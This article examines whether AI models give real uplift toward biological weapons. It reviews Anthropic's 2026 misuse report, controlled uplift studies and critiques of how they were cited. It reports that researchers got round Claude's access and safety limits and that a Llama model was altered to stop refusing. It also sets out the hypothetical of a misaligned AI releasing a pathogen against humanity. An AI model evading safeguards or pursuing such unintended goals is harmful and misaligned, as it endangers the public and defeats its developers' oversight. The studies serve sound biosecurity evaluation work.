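# Credibility costs of bioweapon examples in arguments about AI risk

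## Why did warnings about AI turn to bioweapons?

Since 2023, executives, researchers and politicians who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have often used the example of a biological weapon, a germ or toxin that someone deliberately makes or releases with an AI system's help. Critics, many of them biologists or biosecurity specialists, reply that these warnings overstate how much the AI contributes. A speaker who loses that argument may also suffer a credibility cost, which is the loss of an audience's trust because a claim or example proves weak, uncheckable or apparently self-serving.

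Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set off one such dispute on 10 September 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users it had cut off over the previous eight months, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* counts five biological cases, in one of which Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Anthropic complained that all the scientists involved had tried to get round its limits on access or safety, but did not claim that they meant to build weapons. The virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told the journal *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were basic biology.

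Not everyone took Andersen's side. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against risky virology, asks why people doing basic research would hide who they were. He also collects other reactions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could determine whether the research had any tie to a state weapons programme. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said none of it was evidence of an imminent attack, but he was still very worried.

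### Uplift, and two kinds of AI model

Much of this disagreement is about how much an AI model helps. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers compare people given an AI model with an internet-only control group, who may search the web but not use AI models. The participants are often novices, people with little or no laboratory experience.

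In its September report, Anthropic uses "uplift" more loosely, to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. An investigator who reads a user's messages has no control group to compare them with, so "limited uplift" in the September case is a judgement by Anthropic's staff rather than a measurement.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text. Early sceptics said that an LLM could tell a bad actor nothing that a search engine would not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, disagrees. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything pulled together, and having to hunt for the pieces and probably failing.

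A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs molecules or organisms. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Determining the shape of just one used to take a laboratory months or years. Users of such tools need to know what to ask. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the result.

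AI agents and specialised biological tools are becoming harder to separate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, expects scientists to put their questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that the combination may create capabilities that evaluators would miss if they tested either part alone.

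The distinction between today's chatbots and models built for biological research still matters a good deal when reading the evidence. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, but that models built for biological research could change this, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises a *New York Times* analysis. Quoting only half of his view can make him look like an alarmist or a sceptic.

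### How the example spread

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) begin their account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in spring 2023. OpenAI had just published a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and how they were tested. The company wrote that the model could shorten the search for public but hard-to-find information, and that this would most help people without formal scientific training. A few weeks later, *Science* reported on an MIT exercise in which undergraduates asked chatbots how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. *Foreign Policy*, *Vox* and the *New York Times* ran pieces on AI and engineered disease.

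Politicians took up the bioweapons warning quickly, and in 2023 it went from a company's test document to an international declaration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the warning at a US Senate hearing that July. Before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and the leaders who attended mentioned the concern in a joint declaration. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued around the same time, included a plan to study the question.

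AI companies also wrote bioweapons into their policies through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop such weapons. It called the step precautionary. OpenAI and Google tightened their safeguards in the same year, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* recounts, and Anthropic added that its aim was "not alarmism". When a company says it cannot rule out a risk, it is describing its own uncertainty, but people can easily repeat the statement as a claim about what the model can do.

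Coverage increased in 2026. Esvelt gave Dance chatbot conversations that had alarmed him for *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, but withheld others as too dangerous to share. In June the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter on the subject. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported one expert's fear of a "Mythos" moment for biology, a reference to the Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in software. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

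### Why a pathogen?

Older arguments about AI catastrophe often relied on molecular nanotechnology. In these arguments, a superintelligent system would design molecule-sized machines and use them to kill everyone. Nobody had built such machines, so listeners had to accept a second speculative technology in addition to superintelligence.

A pathogen is an easier threat to believe in because pandemics have happened, and everyone who heard the warnings in 2023 had just lived through one. Some earlier pandemics were far worse. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone. The example also requires no new physics, since pathogens already copy themselves and spread from person to person.

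Officials could also fit the warning into existing work on biological weapons. Governments had signed a treaty banning them decades earlier, and experts and policymakers had long rehearsed for attacks. Lentzos and colleagues mention two tabletop exercises, Dark Winter in 2001 and another in 2021, both built on worst-case scenarios. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers organisation with more than a dozen biosecurity experts, saw a "unique policy window" because governments had become interested. The same person thought the best remedy might be to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders, rather than to regulate AI.

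But a field that already has programmes also has experts, and these experts had heard similar warnings before. Another of the people whom 80,000 Hours interviewed complained of twenty years of claims that some new technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism. A third called the worry about language models "hyperbolic sci-fi stories", though they took biological design tools seriously. The interviews date from roughly 2023, and some of these people may have changed their minds since. Lentzos and colleagues likewise describe a struggle of more than two decades to avoid both apathy and hyperbole about new biology. Far more working specialists were around to contradict a story about pathogens than one about nanotechnology.

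### Three claims under one example

"AI could help cause a biological catastrophe" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The amateur claim is that AI helps a person with little training to carry out a local attack. According to Transformer, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The claim assumes that some people want to carry out such an attack and lack only the skill. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology infers that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use it. This offers some reassurance about biologists, but much less about the untrained people the amateur claim concerns. Trials with novices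 are the natural way to test that claim.

The claim about experts is that AI helps a skilled group or a state to cause a pandemic. These people can already do laboratory work, and the AI would save them time or suggest designs they would not have reached alone. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. One expert in 80,000 Hours similarly separates lone actors and terrorist groups from advanced weapons programmes, mostly those of states. A chatbot's failure to help a beginner is weak evidence about what it or a design tool would do for a virologist.

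Both of these are claims about misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. In the misalignment claim, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, uses a pathogen to kill or disable humanity without any malicious human being involved. This would require a system with such a goal and some way to act on it in the physical world, and showing that a chatbot answers biology questions well establishes neither. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological-weapons project, let alone carrying one out. The legal scholar Matthias Kettemann, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, considers people who misuse powerful AI the more immediate risk, but adds that an AI system that a malicious person has set to work might find ways to do harm that this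 person never planned.

In practice, warnings combine these claims. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes, describes "malicious (but otherwise average) people" who gain "an easy way to kill millions of people". This scenario combines the attacker from the amateur claim with the death toll from the expert claim, so it depends on more assumptions than the amateur claim does. Amodei adds separately that people with expertise could do even greater damage.

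News reports can also mix people's misuse of AI with the loss of human control over it. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, Ortutay (2026) covers both the September cases and the resignation two days earlier of an Anthropic researcher, whose concerns she links to AI's potential to escape human control. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligent AI, as saying of the same cases that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". He may be right about the ban, but the September cases concern human scientists using ordinary Claude models, so they don't justify it without a further argument.

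### How an example can cost a speaker trust

Using the bioweapon example could damage a person's credibility in five independent ways, some of which can apply even when the warning is true.

- The evidence is weaker than the speaker said. A listener who has heard that chatbots make bioweapons easy, and later reads of a trial in which they gave novices no significant help, may discount the next warning as well.
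- Specialists contradict it. Most people cannot judge a virology experiment and have to go by what virologists tell them, so a remark like Andersen's can count for a lot even if it later turns out to be mistaken.
- The speaker seems to gain from it. Ortutay notes that Anthropic was planning to offer its shares to the public in the same autumn in which it published the September report. Appearance is enough for this one: a company may be sincere and still look as if it were advertising how powerful its product is.
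- Nobody can check it. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, in part because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. There may be excellent reasons for such silence, but outsiders are left to take the company's word.
- It does not support the conclusion that the speaker draws from it. Someone might accept every word about misuse, conclude that DNA suppliers should screen their orders, and see no reason in any of it to believe that a misaligned AI will kill everyone.

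## What evidence did the first warnings rest on?

Much of the public case in 2023 rested on a classroom exercise at MIT, a second study by an overlapping team, and research that Anthropic described to the US Senate but did not publish. This evidence concerns models far weaker than today's, but it still matters for credibility because it is what people had when they first gave the warning.

Evidence of this sort can lead to two mistakes. A speaker may claim that AI is already dangerous without checking what people could do without it, or may forecast a future danger from very few observations. A control group with only internet access would correct the first mistake but help much less with the second, because a forecast depends mostly on how models will improve.

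### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a session of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Non-scientist students and instructors split into three groups of three or four, while anyone with graduate-level scientific training sat out. Later accounts often call the participants undergraduates, but the paper doesn't. Each group had one computer, several chatbots including GPT-4, and sixty minutes to find out how much the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The researchers based their paper on what the groups reported.

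The chatbots named four viruses that specialists consider potential pandemic threats. They also pointed to published laboratory literature and answered practical questions about suppliers, mostly without objecting. Nobody tried to make anything. The researchers judged the answers to be much like an expert's, though they noticed at least one important omission.

"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. The paper recommended that outside experts test models before release and that every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its orders. It also suggested that developers remove the riskiest papers from their training data, which it estimated made up less than 1% of the biomedical literature.

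Participants could use search engines on their own devices, but no control group worked with search engines alone, so nobody knows what such a group would have found in the same hour. The participants had also heard experts talk about biological risk beforehand, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most novices would.

Soice and colleagues were fairly open about the limits of their work. They call it "a qualitative classroom exercise" in the methods section and write elsewhere that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts reliably, but neither caveat is in the abstract. Their discussion section also says the results demonstrate that AI can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks, which is a claim about the present that needs a control. Their forecast is based on only three groups and one hour. Even without a comparison with a search engine, the exercise does support a narrower finding,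 that the safety training of early 2023 did not stop chatbots from giving answers that the researchers thought should have been withheld.

### Two versions of one model

Four months later, some of the same researchers turned to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B. One was the version Meta had released. Outsiders had altered the other, which the team called "Spicy", so that it would stop refusing requests.

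The participants posed as terrorists who wanted a historical pandemic virus, which Gopal and colleagues had chosen because most people now have some immunity to it. The participants had to be blatant about their intentions because the researchers wanted to simulate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The researchers reasoned that a 2023 model would refuse openly murderous requests in much the way that the future model would refuse all dangerous ones.

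Eleven of the 17 followed these instructions closely. The released version almost always refused to help, while the altered version almost always tried. The researchers then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information someone would need. No participant had collected enough of it, although one came very close. The models' invented facts and references wasted much of everyone's time. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

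That last result was to be expected, because the other version refused participants' requests. The comparison shows the effect of removing a model's refusals. It does not measure uplift, because participants could search the web throughout and nobody worked from the web alone. The researchers built their checklist from public sources, so an expert evidently didn't need the model. A control group could have shown whether a novice would have needed it.

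Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information could be found elsewhere. They didn't claim otherwise, but argued that a model saves people the trouble of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the model made the task easier.

They mostly avoided claiming a present danger, and wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good. They then wrote, without qualification, that future models will. They reached this conclusion by imagining that the answers models gave in 2023 would become more complete and accurate, which may well be a good guess, but the hackathon didn't test it. On this basis they proposed that developers who release a model's weights should be liable for any catastrophe above a set size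 and required to insure against it.

### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei gave his warning to a much more powerful audience, a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on 25 July 2023. Only five senators were present, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), but the warning spread beyond the hearing. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* described concern in both parties.

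*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to the senators, is more careful than many retellings of it. Amodei wrote that some steps in misusing biology require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He added that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years if appropriate guardrails were not put in place. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, a summary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, gives the same time frame but omits the condition about guardrails.

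The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The absence of a catastrophe by then would not refute him, because he was forecasting what models could do if there were no guardrails. Since 2024, several teams have run controlled studies to test how much models help people.

Amodei based the forecast on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. He described the work "at a very coarse level of detail", offered senators private briefings, and said that officials who had already seen the results found them disquieting. The numbers in his testimony cover how many more chips developers use each year, how much faster chips get, and how much more efficient algorithms become, but not how well any model did on any biological task. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether he was extrapolating from a lot of data or very little. He made no strong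 claim about the present, and his forecast may have been well founded, but senators had to take the forecast on trust.

Amodei also explained why he had picked this risk. He thought the long-term danger of AI systems escaping human control was at least potentially real, but admitted that it might sound like science fiction and was too abstract for lawmakers to handle easily. He suggested that it might be best to approach it indirectly, by addressing more imminent risks as practice. Of these, he described biological misuse in the most detail. A listener could find this approach sensible, or could suspect that the bioweapons warning was partly a way to raise a different worry.

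### Following the footnotes

In late 2023, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn looked up everything a policy paper cited about biological risk and published the results as *Propaganda or Science* (2023). In the policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn treated the paper as a sample of the field's best evidence.

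Before reading the sources, 1a3orn set two tests for them. The "principle of substitution" requires some evidence that an LLM provides information people can't easily get another way. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials, equipment or production, a model that supplies perfect information removes very little of it. 1a3orn compares this to atomic bombs, where governments control refined uranium but don't censor physics textbooks.

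The citations fell into three groups.

- Some were background papers about what LLMs can do in science. In two of them, chemists had connected GPT-4 to specialised tools, as many as 17 in one case. These papers showed little about the danger from the language model itself, because so much human expertise had gone into the tools and instructions around it.
- Others were documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one passage Seger and colleagues wrote that tests of Claude 2 had found "significant potential for biosecurity risk". The Anthropic post behind this says that the effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and gives no data. 1a3orn called the company material the best of the lot, and "more than zero evidence".
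- The remaining two were the MIT classroom exercise and an essay by Jonas Sandbrink, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023).

The essay shows how one experiment can come to look like several. Seger and colleagues cite Sandbrink for the idea that advanced models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. Sandbrink argues that LLMs may lower the barriers to misuse, but he reports no experiment and leaves open how much better they are than search engines at teaching such things. According to 1a3orn, one of his four points about LLMs is little more than a mention of Soice and colleagues. Seger and colleagues also cite Soice and colleagues directly, twice. They also cite a statement from a meeting on AI and biosecurity, and that statement cites Soice and colleagues too. A reader of the policy paper sees three separate sources, but the only experiment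 behind them is the same hour-long classroom exercise with about ten people.

Claims could also get stronger when others cited them. 1a3orn quotes an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group. The overview cites the classroom exercise to support the statement that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. But Soice and colleagues wrote that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a laboratory procedure. The chatbots had only pointed them to instructions that scientists had already published. The people who cited the exercise are therefore more responsible for the mistake about present danger than the people who ran it.

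Later papers continued to cite both MIT studies. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists both in its references, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a much later study of novices, cites Gopal and colleagues. A citation alone doesn't show how much weight anyone gives a paper.

1a3orn was equally critical of the open-weight study, and rewrote its defence for an imaginary world where Google search first appeared in 2020. Google also saves people from searching through journals and makes complex topics easier to understand, yet few would conclude that governments should ban search engines. The analogy works well against the argument as Gopal and colleagues phrased it, but less well against the worry behind it, because a future model might help far more than a search engine does.

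### Where the audit went too far

A co-author of the open-weight study replied in the comments, agreeing that a Google-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous and saying that the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the paper was about future models, and the co-author stood by its argument about those, saying that people use LLMs as cheap experts who can explain an experiment, which a pile of journal articles cannot do. The co-author asked whether the sceptics would bet that LLMs would have roughly no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

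That is a good question, but it doesn't make the hackathon stronger evidence. If the case rests on a general expectation that AI will become useful in biology, the 17 participants add almost nothing to it. The author partly conceded this, saying the experiment had helped make the point clearer to policymakers. That is a reason to stage a demonstration, but 1a3orn objected that people were citing demonstrations as science.

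Other commenters thought that 1a3orn had overstated the case. Seger and colleagues said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky, and they made no prediction about the next generation. They asked developers to assess the risks and hold a model back if these outweighed the benefits, which is a weaker demand than the ban 1a3orn described. Gopal and colleagues asked for liability and insurance rather than a ban, although 1a3orn replied that for open software this would amount to a ban. One commenter thought "more advocacy than science" was roughly fair but a bit exaggerated, and saw no vast misrepresentation of the evidence.

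1a3orn conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but didn't think Seger and colleagues had maintained that distinction either. Despite the footnote, they had also written that it was prudent to assume the next generation of models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. Their policy recommendations were more urgent than their cautious descriptions of the world. One of their co-authors called the criticism valid, both about the quality of the biological literature they had cited and about how strongly they had put the case.

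So the audit is right that the 2023 papers did not show that AI models gave people more help than the internet. A commenter who worked at SecureBio, where several authors of the two MIT studies were based, agreed with that much, and added that even the authors seemed unsure whether they had been trying to show it. The audit is much less damaging to the forecast. A badly supported forecast can still come true, and 1a3orn did not offer evidence that this one was false. (1a3orn also objected that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported most of the groups in the citation chain.)

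### A second audit, a year later

By the end of 2024 there was more to review. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) looked at the public evidence on two ways AI could lead to harm. LLMs could help people find information and plan an attack, and biological design tools could help people create something dangerous. For each, they asked whether anyone had a convincing account of how AI would raise the risk, and whether anyone had tested it properly.

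For LLMs, Peppin and colleagues compared four studies. Only the classroom exercise did not compare using an LLM with using the internet alone. RAND and OpenAI later ran studies that made this comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk went beyond the available scientific evidence.

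They also made an argument close to 1a3orn's blocker principle. Information is an early step in a long chain that includes getting materials, doing skilled laboratory work and releasing the result, and they knew of no study that connected help with information to success at the later steps. They considered design tools still unreliable, even at tasks within the tools' own field, and most useful to people who already had expertise and resources. They also noticed that AI safety researchers and specialists in biological risk rarely cited each other, which may help explain why a single classroom exercise spread so widely with so little challenge.

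According to the caption of the review's table of four studies, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table marks the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A non-significant result in a small study also doesn't show that there is no effect. Still, Peppin and colleagues distinguished between present and future risk more consistently than most people had in 2023. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and warned that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as a dismissal of that risk.

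Several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral, which build language models and could expect to bear some of the cost of strict rules. That doesn't make their reading of the studies wrong, but anyone who discounts the MIT papers because of their funding should probably discount this reading to a similar degree.

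## Do AI models help people with biology on paper?

From 2024 on, researchers compared people who had an LLM and the internet with people who had only the internet, a control group that the two MIT studies had lacked. The first two of these studies found no clear benefit from the LLM, while later ones, with better models, found large benefits. All of them scored only written answers, either plans rated by graders or multiple-choice questions, and none tested whether participants could make anything work.

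### How to measure uplift without a laboratory

The researchers decide who takes part, since a model that is no use to a virologist may still help a novice. They divide the participants, usually at random, into groups with and without an LLM, and set everyone the same task. Some tasks are open-ended, such as writing a plan for a fictional attack, and experts grade the results. Others are exam questions with an answer key. Ideally the graders don't know who had an LLM, because an expert who expects the model to help may mark its users more generously. The uplift is the gap between the groups' scores, which researchers report in points or as a ratio.

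The choice of model version also affects the result. Public chatbots refuse to answer many dangerous questions, so a study that uses them measures the model and its safeguards together. That is the right thing to measure if the concern is misuse by ordinary customers. Testing a version without refusals gives a better idea of what information the model can provide, which matters more if someone steals the model or downloads an open-weight one.

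### Two studies of 2023 models

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, with goals ranging from global catastrophe to destabilising a region. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had either LLM A or LLM B, as RAND calls them. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. RAND suggested that every team include someone with relevant biology experience, so the participants were not mainly novices.

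Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high operational score couldn't make up for a very low biological one. One team got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been almost 2.9.

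On RAND's scale, plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

Twelve plans is a very small sample, but the result is still informative. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to about 0.8 points better. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but not one large enough to raise a plan's score from 3.5 to 7.

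This applies to the chatbots available to the public in 2023. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. A team's makeup seemed to matter more than the LLM. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual skills, all with access to a model. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or LLMs, got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all fifteen teams. The third, whose members were very experienced with LLMs, got the highest score, 5.24, but relied mostly on academic papers. Fewer experts graded its plan, and they didn't hold the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

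OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4. All the participants worked alone for up to five hours on five questions, one for each stage from idea to attack. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

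On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people with GPT-4 were no faster. The larger difference among biologists could be due to their expertise or to the model they used. OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and the students didn't get it.

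OpenAI described its finding as "at most a mild uplift", but it also admitted that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects, so "at most" is a bit too strong. Participants' search histories showed that dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, which made the internet-only group hard to outperform. This supports the sceptics, and in particular 1a3orn's principle of substitution.

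### Larger gains with later models

By 2026 the evidence had changed. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems ("in silico" means on a computer). Ten novices, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered exam questions, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding tasks, either with LLMs or without them, and most did only one task. Participants with LLMs could switch between several leading models of 2025.

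The abstract states that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high with LLMs (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, between three and four times as high. That is a big improvement and much too clear to be chance, but novices with the best chatbots of the time still got about five in six answers wrong.

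The average hides large differences between the tests. The experts in this table had the internet but no LLM.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with LLMs | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | no score |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no score |

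Novices with LLMs outscored experts without them on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the Virology Capabilities Test and others like it. The novices in this comparison all came from the group of ten, and none were biologists. The result shows that a chatbot can make up for a lot of missing knowledge in an exam, but not that its user is as capable as a virologist.

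LLMs often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with LLMs scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices did clearly better than the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, but a few of them had found some of its questions online, so that result is hard to interpret. Novices were also bad at telling when they were right. When those with an LLM said they were 100% confident, their answers were correct only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake would matter more in a long project than in an exam, because the next step would build on it.

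Unlike in the other rows of the table, LLMs gave no advantage on Long-Form Virology, the last row and the longest task at up to 13 hours. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the most important published paper, which left less for a model to find. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right source. Gopal and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 but didn't measure the effect. The researchers had also mistakenly left part of the question out of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way.

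The abstract of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says that 89.6% of participants with LLMs "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This number deserves more suspicion than the paper's others, because the body of the paper describes these participants as giving no indication of difficulty. The researchers invited everyone to comment after each task, suggested topics that did not include safeguards, and used software to sort the comments. Participants who never mentioned safeguards counted towards the 89.6%. The software also found complaints about LLM refusals from 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no LLM. The safeguards may well have been weak, but this number is poor evidence for it.

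### Anthropic's own trials

Anthropic has run similar trials before releasing its models and reports them in its system cards. In 2025, novices who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as an internet-only group. Later that year, on a different task, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it. In 2026, experts with Claude Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available marks, about 1.7 times the 37% earned by experts with only the internet.

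These ratios don't show that newer models help less, because the participants and the tasks also changed. A ratio also depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If the internet-only group earns 37% of the marks, a perfect score for everyone using the model gives a ratio of only 2.7. Experts start with higher scores than novices, so they have less room to improve.

The same arithmetic may make Anthropic's own standard impossible to meet. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They point out that the internet-only group in the Opus 4 trial scored 25%, and that Anthropic had set fivefold uplift as the mark of "significant additional risk". Reaching that mark would take a score of 125%. The system card doesn't explain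 whether a score can go above 100%. If it can't, Claude could have written a perfect plan for every participant and still fallen short.

None of these ratios is evidence that anyone produced a plan that would work. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote of an earlier trial that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail. A year later, experts using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but Anthropic's graders still judged no plan fully viable. A half-right plan earns half the marks in a trial, even though one serious error can be enough to stop a real project. Scores could therefore rise for years with little change in the danger, which could then increase quickly once the last serious errors disappear.

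### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so companies mostly rely on exams they can give directly to a model. Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common ones. Its questions describe problems in laboratory work with viruses, often with a picture, and ask what has gone wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote them to be practical and hard to look up. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by watching others because written instructions convey it poorly.

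Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. This makes scores look low. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 77% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only about 21% of the time, which is roughly what experts score. A random guess has at best a 1 in 16 chance of being right, on questions with four statements, so the 5.1% that novices scored with the internet alone may be no better than luck.

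In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even on questions chosen to fit their specialities. By 2026 open-weight models were outscoring experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 of them on the questions that don't need pictures. The best, GLM-5.2, got 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. With six statements to a question, this would mean judging about 91% of individual statements correctly rather than 77%, which is a smaller gap than the overall scores suggest.

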